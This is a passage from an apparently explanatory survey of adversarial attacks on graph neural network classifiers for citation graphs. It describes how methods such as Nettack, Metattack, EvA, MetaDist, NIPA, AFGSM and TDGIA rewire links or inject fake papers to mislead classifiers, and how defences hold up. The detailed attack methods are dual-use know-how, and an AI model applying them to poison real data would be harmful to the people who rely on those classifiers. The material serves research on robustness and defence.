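and it must be more than half the highest possible value. Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which occurs with four other words, and "approach", which occurs with 100. The highest possible score is $\frac12(\frac14+\frac1{100})=0.13$, so a new word needs more than 0.065. A word that occurs only with "bayesian" scores 0.125 and passes, while one that occurs only with "approach" scores 0.005 and fails.

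In the experiments without the limit, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which none of these papers had originally contained. With the limit, it most often changed words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Researchers have since disputed whether passing such tests makes an attack hard to notice.

### Nettack's results

In the main tests, Zügner and colleagues set the budget at $d+2$ changes, the same number as in the toy calculation, but they chose it because papers with many links had proved harder to attack. They used CiteSeer and Cora-ML, a separate version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. In each of five random splits, they attacked 40 papers that the surrogate had classified correctly. They then trained the real classifiers on the altered graph, which makes this a poisoning attack. The table gives the share of target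 papers that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Graph | Classifier | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, influencer | Random wrong-class links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 84% | 17% | 68% | 52% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 59% | 46% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| CiteSeer | Column Network | 76% | 20% | 54% | 52% |
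| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 48% | 38% |

Column Network is another neural network that combines information from neighbouring papers, and DeepWalk represents papers using only their links. Nettack designed its changes on a simple surrogate model, without any information about either method, but the changes still worsened the classifications of both.

In the toy calculation, $d+2$ wrong-class links always flip the label. But when the team linked targets to random papers from other classes, the GCN still labelled 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly. One likely reason is that the toy calculation has only one wrong class. Random papers from several wrong classes favour different labels, whereas Nettack can select papers that all favour the same one. Most of Nettack's effect therefore came from which changes it made rather than how many.

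Influencer attacks, which used five random neighbours of the target, were much weaker than direct attacks. They also required the attacker to know about 75% of the graph, while a direct attack did considerable damage when the attacker knew only the 10% closest to the target.

Papers with many links were slightly harder to attack, even though the attack had a larger budget for them. After the attack, the classifier correctly labeled 0.3% of papers with one to five links and 5% of papers with more than 100. Researchers still use Nettack as a benchmark, and Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison of attacks.

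### Attacks that delete a single link

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, considered an attacker who can submit altered graphs to the classifier and see the label it predicts, which Nettack's attacker never does. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The program makes a fixed number of changes to the graph, then receives +1 if the predicted label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.

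To avoid comparing every pair of papers, the program chooses one end of a link first and the other end second. Let $s$ be the current graph and target, $a_1$ the first paper and $a_2$ the second. The program learns two functions that estimate the final reward, related by

$$Q_1(s,a_1)=\max_{a_2}Q_2(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The value of choosing a given paper first is therefore the value of the best link that starts there. On Cora, each change requires comparing at most 5,416 options instead of almost 3.7 million pairs of papers.

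In the tests on citation graphs, the attacker could delete only one link, within two steps of the target, after training. The GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora, from 71.6% to 62.7% on CiteSeer, and from 79.9% to 72.8% on PubMed. Because only one deletion was allowed, Dai and colleagues could also try every permitted deletion, and the best possible attack lowered accuracy on Cora to 70.7%. The predicted label of roughly one Cora paper in ten therefore depended on a single link. In the toy calculation no single deletion can flip a label, but real papers often have neighbours from several fields and may already be close to the boundary between two labels.

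The program could also attack papers without access to the classifier's predictions for them. On 500 other Cora papers, it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletions reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the best possible deletions reduced it to 70.8%.

Dai and colleagues tried two other methods, one that followed the gradient of the loss and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts. All three methods came within about 1.2 percentage points of the best possible result on each citation graph. A test with only one deletion is too easy to show which method searches better. Later researchers mostly turned to gradients.

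### Metattack

Attacking every paper separately would be slow and would require many changes to the graph in total. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first poisoning attack designed to lower a node classifier's accuracy across the whole graph, which became known as Metattack.

Metattack estimates how each change will affect training by treating the adjacency matrix as an adjustable setting of the training process. Suppose the surrogate starts with weights $\theta_0$ and trains for $T$ steps of size $\alpha$. The attacker calculates

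$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}=\nabla_A\,\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta_T}(A,X)\big),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big)$$

Every $\theta_t$ depends on $A$, so the calculation has to go back through all the training steps, of which there were 100 in the experiments. The result, called a meta-gradient, has one entry for each pair of papers. It estimates how much the attacker's loss after training would rise if the link between them became slightly stronger. For papers that already have a link, the attacker can only remove it, so the sign has to be reversed:

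$$S(u,v)=(1-2A_{uv})\,\big[\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}\big]_{uv}$$

Metattack adds or removes the link with the highest score, retrains the surrogate, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It applies the same limit on degrees as Nettack.

The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of the test papers. In the strongest version of Metattack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean graph, uses it to predict the missing labels, and treats the predictions as correct.

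With 10% of papers labelled and a budget of 5% of all links (about 400 changes on Cora-ML), Metattack raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on CiteSeer. On CiteSeer, both the GCN and Column Network did worse after the attack than a simple classifier that used only the text, so using the links had become a disadvantage. Applying Nettack to one random paper after another raised the GCN's error rate on CiteSeer to 31.9%, but this method was too slow to run on Cora-ML.

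Another experiment showed that the altered links did their harm mainly by causing the classifier to learn bad weights. After Metattack had changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a classifier trained on the clean graph still reached 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. But a classifier trained on the altered graph reached only 52% on the clean graph.

About 81% of Metattack's changes were additions, and most of these linked papers from different classes. This reduces homophily, but that alone does not explain the damage. A baseline called DICE also reduces homophily, by removing random links within classes and adding random links between them. Although DICE had all the correct labels, it raised the error rate on Cora-ML to only 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's added links with genuine ones in several ways and found no clear difference, only a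 slight tendency to connect papers that had few links or were far apart. They did not determine what made these links so harmful.

### Treating links as probabilities

Metattack chooses its links one after another and never reconsiders a choice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusted all the possible changes together. They gave each pair of papers a number $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker changes the link between them and 0 otherwise. During the search, $s_i$ may take any value between 0 and 1, and the numbers may add up to no more than the budget $\Delta$. This is called a relaxation of the original problem. It allows the attacker to refine an attack in small steps:

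$$s^{(t)}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\left[s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big)\right]$$

The function $f$ is low when the classifier does badly, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ moves the result to the nearest point within the limits by subtracting the same amount from every number, then replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Suppose the budget is one link and a step produces the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and replacing −0.1 with 0 brings the total to 1.

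At the end, the attacker treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of changes, and uses the set that does the most damage without exceeding the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

With 5% of links changed after training, PGD raised the GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 37.1% on CiteSeer. The CiteSeer result came from a version that used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Metattack reached only 22.7% and 31.2% in the same test, but Zügner and Günnemann designed it for a classifier that trains on the altered graph.

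Xu and colleagues also devised a version for that situation, which alternates between retraining the classifier and improving the attack. It did about as well as Metattack, with 30.8% against 29.6% on Cora and 39.6% against 39.7% on CiteSeer. They warned that the comparison was not fully fair, because their retraining procedure might have produced poor weights even without an attack.

The basic version of PGD is a weak poisoning attack. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) used it with cross-entropy to change 5% of the links in Cora, then trained a new GCN on the altered graph. Accuracy was 83.7%, slightly higher than the 82.8% for the clean graph. The margin version lowered accuracy only to 80.5%. An attack that succeeds against fixed weights may therefore fail once the classifier is retrained. Conversely, Metattack's changes had little effect on weights learned beforehand.

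### Searching large graphs in blocks

PGD stores a number for every pair of papers. Cora has fewer than four million pairs, but ogbn-arxiv has about 14.3 billion, and at four bytes each, the numbers alone would take up 57 gigabytes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Simon Geisler and colleagues reduced the memory requirement with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small random subset of the pairs at a time.

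The attacker draws a random block of pairs and updates only their numbers, using the same kind of gradient step as in PGD. Pairs with high values stay in the block, and new random pairs replace the rest. The attacker repeats this many times, draws several sets of changes from the final probabilities and keeps the best. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) compares the process to survival of the fittest. It gives the budget condition as

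$$\mathbb E\big[\text{number of changes}\big]=\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}\le\Delta$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of changing the link between papers $i$ and $j$. The budget therefore holds on average, and a particular draw may contain more or fewer changes.

The memory PR-BCD needs depends on the size of the block instead of the number of node pairs in the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv with blocks of one million pairs and replaced the low-value pairs over 200 rounds. Even if every round had brought in a million new pairs, the search would have covered only about 1.4% of all the pairs in the graph. PR-BCD makes attacks on graphs this large possible, but the best links to add or remove may never enter a block.

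Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested PR-BCD in *EvA* (2025) with a budget of 1% of the links that touch the attacked papers. The attack reduced the GCN's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 70.5% to 66.3%.

### EvA

Akhondzadeh and colleagues returned to the genetic algorithm, which had attracted little interest since 2018. In their evolutionary attack, EvA, each candidate is a list of links to change, and its length is the budget. The attacker starts with a population of random lists, applies each to the graph and measures the classifier's accuracy. The lists that give the lowest accuracy are the most likely to become parents of the next generation.

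EvA produces a new list by joining the beginning of one parent to the end of another. For example, if one parent changes links 3, 17, 42 and 90 and the other changes links 8, 25, 61 and 77, a cut in the middle gives 3, 17, 61 and 77. EvA then replaces some entries at random. Each replacement must involve an attacked paper that the classifier still labels correctly, so the search does not use changes on papers whose labels it has already flipped. The process does not need gradients or knowledge of the classifier's weights.

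EvA is an evasion attack. In the main tests, the GCN trained on part of the graph, and the attack came after training, when the test papers were present. As in the PR-BCD result for ogbn-arxiv, the budget is a percentage of the links that touch the attacked papers. If the attacked papers make up a tenth of the papers in a graph the size of Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows roughly 75 changes, compared with about 400 when the budget is 5% of all links. EvA's figures are therefore not comparable with those for Metattack or PGD.

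With this 5% budget on Cora-ML, EvA lowered the GCN's accuracy to 53.0% and PR-BCD lowered it to 66.5%. With a 10% budget, accuracy fell to 42.0% under EvA and 58.5% under PR-BCD. On PubMed, also with a 10% budget, it fell to 42.9% under EvA and 55.5% under PR-BCD. Across their experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more, on average, than the best previous attack.

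They give several reasons why gradient methods missed these solutions. One is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a link's strength, but the attacker has to add or remove the whole link. The toy calculation shows how misleading the gradient can be. For a paper with two neighbours, let $w$ be the total strength of its added wrong-field links. The average is $(3-w)/(3+w)$, and its slope at $w=0$ is $-2/3$. If the slope stayed the same, two added links would make the average negative. Two links actually leave it at 1/5, and the attacker needs four to make it negative.

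On Cora-ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found cases where the gradient had the wrong sign. Zügner and colleagues had observed the same in 2018, which is why Nettack calculates the effect of each complete change on its surrogate model.

The effect of changing one link can also depend on which other links change. In the Cora-ML tests, changing either link in some pairs lowered the loss, but changing both raised it. A gradient measures the effect of each link separately, so it doesn't capture this interaction. The results for single targets fit this explanation. PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attacker could change only one link, but EvA did better with two or more. When the attacker could make up to ten changes per paper, PR-BCD failed on 16 papers and EvA on two.

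A third problem is the choice of loss. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and gradient methods must use a substitute such as cross-entropy, which can rise without any new errors. EvA uses accuracy directly, and this made the largest difference. At a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a genetic algorithm similar to the 2018 version left accuracy at 78.9%. Better random replacements alone reduced it to 72.5%, using accuracy as the goal alone reduced it to 54.0%, and both changes together reduced it to 53.0%.

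The choice of loss does not explain the whole gap, because PR-BCD used a substitute loss designed to avoid wasting changes on papers that were already misclassified. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PR-BCD also gets stuck at solutions that no small step can improve, while random replacements let EvA escape them. More steps or larger blocks improved PR-BCD only slightly.

On ogbn-arxiv, EvA outperformed PR-BCD only when it split the attacked papers into groups and attacked one group after another. With a 1% budget and no splitting, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 66.9%, slightly less effective than PR-BCD, which reduced it to 66.3%. With splitting, EvA reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Splitting also improved PR-BCD, but EvA remained ahead.

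EvA requires the attacker to run the classifier on every candidate in every generation, and an outsider might not be able to make that many queries. The attacker also needs the correct labels of the attacked papers, or good guesses, to measure accuracy.

### MetaDist

Gradient attacks have improved too. Peng and Xu's MetaDist, presented at AAAI in 2026, is a poisoning attack that follows Metattack's basic procedure. It calculates a meta-gradient, changes one link and retrains the surrogate. Peng and Xu changed the loss and the predictions used in place of the missing labels.

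Metattack assigns one predicted label to each unlabelled paper and keeps it throughout the attack. MetaDist keeps the full set of probabilities instead. One surrogate, the "teacher", starts with weights learned on the clean graph and gives paper $i$ the probability $p_{ic}$ of belonging to class $c$. A second surrogate, the "student", trains on the altered graph and gives the probability $q_{ic}$. The attacker looks for links that raise

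$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}=\frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i\in V_U}\sum_c q_{ic}\ln\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}}$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled papers. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's.

The advantage of this loss lies in which papers dominate its gradient. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 99%. One paper is undecided, with the student giving each class 50%. For another paper, the student already gives the wrong class 99%. The total size of the gradient with respect to the student's scores is as follows:

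| Loss | Undecided paper | Paper already misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | 2.30 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy gives the paper that is already misclassified about twice as much weight as the undecided paper, whose label another link may still change. The new loss gives the undecided paper about 13 times as much weight as the misclassified one. EvA also avoids wasting effort on papers that are already misclassified, by measuring accuracy. So at least part of the weakness of earlier gradient attacks came from their loss, not from their use of gradients.

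The teacher's predictions also become outdated as the graph changes. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student, leaving no difference to measure. MetaDist therefore updates the teacher's weights by one small step in each round, using the student's final training gradient.

Peng and Xu labelled 10% of the papers, changed 5% of all links and trained new classifiers on the altered graphs. Their main target was a two-layer GCN, but they also tested a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows accuracy after the attacks. AtkSE (2022) combines gradients from several stages to make them more stable, and GraD (2023) uses a different loss to focus on uncertain papers.

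| Attack | Cora, GCN | CiteSeer, GCN | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GAT | Cora-ML, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Metattack | 75.2% | 68.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| AtkSE | 77.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 83.6% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 71.6% | 82.5% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 66.6% | 76.8% |

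MetaDist reduced the GCN's accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points more than Metattack did, but by only 2 to 3 points more than the best competing attack on each graph. Its lead over the best competing attack was smaller against the GAT, where it practically tied with AtkSE on Cora-ML. On Cora, MetaDist reduced the GCN's accuracy by over 15 points but the GAT's by only about 6, probably partly because the surrogate models were also GCNs.

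Most of the gain came from the new loss. When Peng and Xu replaced it with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the roles of teacher and student, the GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer after the attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. Keeping the teacher fixed raised it only to 61.5%.

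## Attacks that add fake papers, from 2018

Real citation manipulation mostly works by adding new papers, so injection attacks resemble it more closely than rewiring does. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied injection in *TDGIA* because publishing a fake paper is easier than changing an existing paper's citations. The attacker chooses both the fake paper's content and its references.

A fake paper can also do more damage per link. In the toy calculation, it takes four links to existing wrong-field papers, each scoring −1, to flip the label of a paper with two neighbours. An attacker who writes a new paper can give it more extreme content. If the fake paper scores −5, one link is enough:

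$$\frac{3-5}{3+1}=-\frac12$$

More generally, one fake paper scoring $-s$ flips a paper with $d$ neighbours if $s$ is greater than $d+1$.

The usual limit on the range of content values is loose, because a fake paper can have an extreme value in every position at once, which is rare in real papers. The attacker also chooses the values directly, and there may be no title or abstract that would produce them. Researchers did not begin to attack with readable text until 2024.

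These attacks also depend on the classifier treating citations as two-way links. A new fake paper can cite older papers, but they cannot cite it back. If a trained classifier used only the papers that each paper cites, adding a fake paper could not change an older paper's label.

### Greedy and Greedy-GAN

*Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such attacks. The attacker has full access to the classifier and knows the correct labels of the target papers. In the simpler attack, Greedy, the fake papers start with no words or links. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient of the classifier's error on the targets with respect to every possible link and word, then adds the link and the word with the largest gradients. Fake papers can link to real papers or to one another.

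Papers built this way may contain unlikely combinations of words. The second attack, Greedy-GAN, therefore adds a discriminator, a small neural network that tries to tell fake content from real content. The attacker raises

$$J+c\,L$$

where $J$ is the classifier's error on the targets, $L$ is the discriminator's error and $c$ sets how much realism matters. After every 100 changes to the fake papers, the discriminator trains for 10 rounds on the new versions.

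In one experiment, the attacker added three fake papers, with about five links each, to mislead a trained GCN about a single paper. Under Greedy, the GCN labelled 8% of such targets correctly on Cora and 9% on CiteSeer. In another experiment, the attacker targeted 100 random papers, using fake papers that made up 2.5% of the graph and had about ten links each. On Cora, accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3% under Greedy and 9% under Greedy-GAN, while random fake papers left it at 79%. This was a large budget, equal on Cora to about 68 fake papers and 680 links, or nearly seven links per target, when the average Cora paper has 3.9 links.

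The team trained a separate detector on randomly generated fakes to check whether the attacks' papers looked real. On Cora, its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of flagged papers that are fake, was 0.67 for Greedy's papers and 0.47 for Greedy-GAN's. A detector trained on the attacks' own output might have done better.

Papers with many links again seemed harder to attack. After Greedy's attack in one CiteSeer run, the classifier still correctly labelled 4% of the targets with up to five links, 25% of those with six to ten, 50% of those with 11 to 20, and all of those with more than 20. The percentages imply that these groups contained 81, 12, 6 and 1 papers, so the run provides little evidence about well-connected papers.

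### NIPA

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, turned injection into a poisoning attack on the whole graph. Their method, NIPA, lets the attacker choose the fake papers' links and labels, and the classifier then learns from those labels. Choosing labels is plausible for a dataset such as ogbn-arxiv, where authors help choose their papers' subject areas. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels, and trains a stand-in for the real classifier.

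Like the link-deleting attack by Dai and colleagues, NIPA trains a program with rewards and splits each change into separate choices: a fake paper, another paper to link it to, and a new label for the fake paper. The program receives +1 if the change lowers the stand-in classifier's accuracy on a set of validation papers and −1 otherwise. With 281 fake papers on Cora-ML, splitting the choices means the program scores only 3,379 options per change instead of about six million combinations.

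NIPA gives each fake paper the average of the real content vectors plus random noise, without optimising the content. Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to real content, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is large for word vectors made up mostly of zeros.

Each fake paper had about as many links as an average real one. The table shows the GCN's accuracy after training on the altered graph.

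| Fake papers added | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| 1%, NIPA | 70.1% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| 10%, NIPA | 62.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| 10%, NIPA with random labels | 63.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| 10%, random links and labels | 71.5% | 75.6% | 77.0% |

Choosing the labels added only one to two percentage points to the damage at the 10% level. Random fake papers were also harmful, causing more than 60% as much loss as NIPA on Cora-ML. Much of the effect therefore came from filling a tenth of the graph with false data, regardless of how the attacker arranged it.

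### AFGSM

Reinforcement learning is slow on large graphs. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a direct calculation, the approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM). AFGSM is a poisoning attack on one target paper at a time. The attacker knows the graph and training labels but not the real classifier, and uses the same surrogate as Nettack, a two-layer GCN without ReLU.

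AFGSM adds fake papers one by one and assumes that a single addition barely changes the degrees of existing papers. Let $x$ be the fake paper's content vector and $\tilde d$ its number of links, including its link to itself. Let $\hat e_i$ be $1/\sqrt{\tilde d\,\tilde D_{ii}}$ if the fake paper is linked to paper $i$ and 0 otherwise. The surrogate's score for class $c$ on the target $v_0$ is then approximately

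$$\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c}+\hat e_{v_0}\,\hat e^{T}XW_c+\Big(\hat e^{T}\hat A_{v_0}+\frac{\hat e_{v_0}}{\tilde d}\Big)x^{T}W_c$$

where $W_c$ is the column of $W$ for class $c$ and $\hat A_{v_0}$ is the target's column of $\hat A$. The first term is the original score. The second is the influence of the other papers linked to the fake one, which reaches the target through it. The third is the influence of the fake paper's own words.

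The bracket in the third term is never negative, so a word helps the attack if the surrogate associates it more strongly with the wrong class than with the correct one:

$$x_i=1\quad\text{if}\quad W_{i,c_{\text{new}}}>W_{i,c_{\text{old}}}$$

This condition does not involve the links, so the attacker can find the useful words once and reuse the list. The attacker gives each fake paper a random selection from the list, with as many words as an average real paper. Two words may appear together only if they also do so in some real paper. The attacker then chooses the links with the most favourable gradients.

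In the experiments, the attacker could use ten fake papers and 20 links against each of 50 targets. The table shows how many targets a GCN labelled correctly after retraining. Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted Nettack and Metattack to change only the fake papers.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Random fake papers | 86.8% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
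| Nettack, adapted | 32.4% | 24.8% | 15.2% |
| Metattack, adapted | 18.8% | 10.4% | Too slow |
| AFGSM | 30.4% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| AFGSM, surrogate retrained after each fake paper | 21.2% | 10.4% | 13.6% |

AFGSM's main advantage is speed. Metattack did slightly more damage on Cora but took up to 3,000 times as long in tests on another citation graph. The budget was again large, since ten fake papers can give a target more than twice as many new neighbours as the average Cora paper has.

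The attack was much weaker when the attacker chose only the links and gave the fake papers random content. Changing words had mattered little for Nettack because it could make only small changes to real papers. Much of injection's power therefore comes from the freedom to write the whole paper. Attacks also did much less damage when no fake paper was linked directly to the target.

### KDD Cup 2020

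Most of these tests used small graphs and undefended classifiers. KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, set a harder task. Teams submitted attacks and defences for a citation graph with 659,574 papers, 2,878,577 links and 18 labels. According to THUDM's *GIAAD*, a public release of the contest's data, the papers came from the academic search engine AMiner and each content vector represented the words of a paper's title.

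Attackers could add up to 500 papers with up to 100 links each, after the classifiers had been trained. This allowed up to 50,000 links, one for each of the 50,000 test papers. Attackers had the graph and the training labels, but not the test labels or the classifiers.

Zou and colleagues report that most of the top attacks reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%, but did far less damage to the 12 best defences. An attack's score was a weighted average of those defences' accuracy, with the most weight on the ones that stayed most accurate under attack. This average was 68.6% without an attack, and the strongest of the top five entries lowered it only to 64.9%.

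*Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense* (2020) reports an attack in which fake papers cut the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 60% to 30%. The researchers' own defended model gave 89% of the target papers the same label as before. They tested that model on their own attack, so the 89% figure does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

The contest had a flaw that favoured the defenders, who had the test papers, without the labels, while they built their classifiers. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* that a defender could memorise the real papers and treat any others as fake.

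### TDGIA

After the contest, Zou and colleagues designed a stronger attack on the same graph. Most contestants had spread their links evenly over the test papers. TDGIA, the topological defective graph injection attack, concentrates them on papers that are easy to influence. It gives paper $v$ the weakness score

$$\lambda_v=\frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,b}}+\frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the paper's degree and $b$ is the maximum number of links for a fake paper. The first term is the weight that a GCN would give a new neighbour, and the second is the weight in a network that takes a plain average. With $k_1=0.9$, $k_2=0.1$ and $b=100$, a paper with one link scores 0.19 and a paper with 25 links scores 0.022, so the first is almost nine times as attractive a target.

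The attacker also trains a surrogate and multiplies $\lambda_v$ by a factor that rises with $p_v$, the surrogate's current probability for the label it originally predicted. Papers whose labels have probably flipped already therefore move down the list. After linking a batch of fake papers to the highest-scoring targets, the attacker adjusts their content to lower the average of

$$\max(r+\ln p_v,\,0)^2$$

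over the targets. Simply lowering $\ln p_v$ would waste effort on papers that the surrogate already gets wrong, because its slope, $1/p_v$, grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. Under the new loss, a paper stops counting once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$, which is about 2% if $r=4$. The attacker repeats both steps until the budget runs out.

Against the 12 contest defences, TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy from 68.6% to 60.5%, more than twice the drop from the best contest entry. Placing the links at weak points almost doubled the damage compared with other placements. But Zou and colleagues had an advantage over the contestants, who had to submit their attacks without seeing the defences. Many defences discarded papers with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues gave each fake paper at most 88.

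TDGIA also lowered the weighted accuracy of seven classifiers on ogbn-arxiv from 71.3% to 58.5% by adding 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. AFGSM, which Zou and colleagues adapted to attack after training, lowered it to 67.0%.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on TDGIA, built the Graph Robustness Benchmark to compare attacks and defences under common rules. They kept the test papers out of training to remove the contest's flaw. Attackers can see the whole graph except the test labels, but they do not know which classifier or defence they face. They may make a limited number of queries. In the benchmark's example attack on Cora, the attacker can add 20 fake papers with up to 20 links each.

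The benchmark also divides the test papers into three groups by degree (number of links). On the AMiner graph from the contest, the groups averaged 2.0, 5.1 and 13.3 links per paper. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten highest-ranked classifiers on this graph, nine of which included some form of defence.

| Test papers | No attack | Random fake papers | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links | 59.1% | 57.6% | 52.4% |
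| Medium | 67.2% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Many links | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| All | 66.7% | 65.8% | 60.8% |

TDGIA lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for papers with few links, but by only 0.5 points for papers with many. Papers with few links are also the hardest to classify without an attack, because the classifier has few neighbours to use. The defences made a large difference. TDGIA reduced an undefended GAT's accuracy on all test papers from 68.0% to 56.6%, but a GAT whose training included attacked graphs dropped only from 67.9% to 67.7%.

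### The homophily penalty

Chen and colleagues explained in 2022 why injection could be so strong against an ordinary GCN and so weak against some defences. They proved that, on a fixed GCN without ReLU, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack with an equal or larger budget. The proof starts with a modification attack that links target $u$ to an existing paper $v$. An injection attacker can instead place a new paper between $u$ and $v$ and choose its content so that $u$ receives exactly the same scores. The attacker can then adjust the content further to increase the damage to $u$. However, the budget counts fake papers for injection and changed links for modification, and a fake paper may have many links.

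This extra adjustment also makes the fake paper easier to spot. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, each step of the optimisation leaves the fake paper's content no more similar to the target's than before, and usually less so. Their content-based measure of homophily, for paper $u$, is

$$h_u=\frac{r_u\cdot X_u}{\lVert r_u\rVert\,\lVert X_u\rVert},\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}$$

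where $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $d_u$ is its degree. This cosine similarity is 1 if $r_u$ and $X_u$ point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

To illustrate this with the toy calculation, suppose each content vector has two numbers and a paper's score is the first minus the second. The target and its two neighbours have content (1, 0), and ordinary wrong-field papers have (0, 1). If all neighbours have equal weight, the target's homophily is 1 before the attack. Four wrong-field links flip its label and reduce its homophily to 0.45. One fake paper with content (−2, 3) scores −5 and also flips the label, but it reduces homophily to 0. The target's similarity to the fake paper is −0.55, compared with 0 for an ordinary wrong-field paper, so a filter that deletes every link with negative similarity would remove the fake paper's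 link and keep the ordinary wrong-field ones.

Chen and colleagues proved that such a filter can make injection no more harmful than modification. Their proof assumes that all papers with the same label have identical content, which is never true of real papers. The experiments still supported the result, as several existing attacks barely affected classifiers that ignored or gave less weight to links between dissimilar papers.

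An attacker who expects such a filter can avoid extreme content. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for fake papers that differ from their neighbours, so that the attacker looks for

$$\max_{A',X'}\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(A',X'),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u$$

where $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of fake papers. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is the original attack. As $\lambda$ grows, the attacker gives up some damage in exchange for fake papers that resemble their neighbours.

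Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on a three-layer GCN, then applied them to other classifiers that had already been trained. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier that filtered links by similarity. In the "random links" attack, the attacker optimised only the content. The last column shows the accuracy of a neural network that used only the text, so fake papers could not affect it.

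| Graph | No attack | Random links | Random links, with penalty | TDGIA | TDGIA, with penalty | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1% | 52.6% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| CiteSeer | 74.9% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

With the penalty, TDGIA made even the best of these filters perform worse than the text-only network on all three graphs, so a user would have done better to ignore the citations. Tests without the penalty would have made the same filters look almost immune on Cora and CiteSeer.

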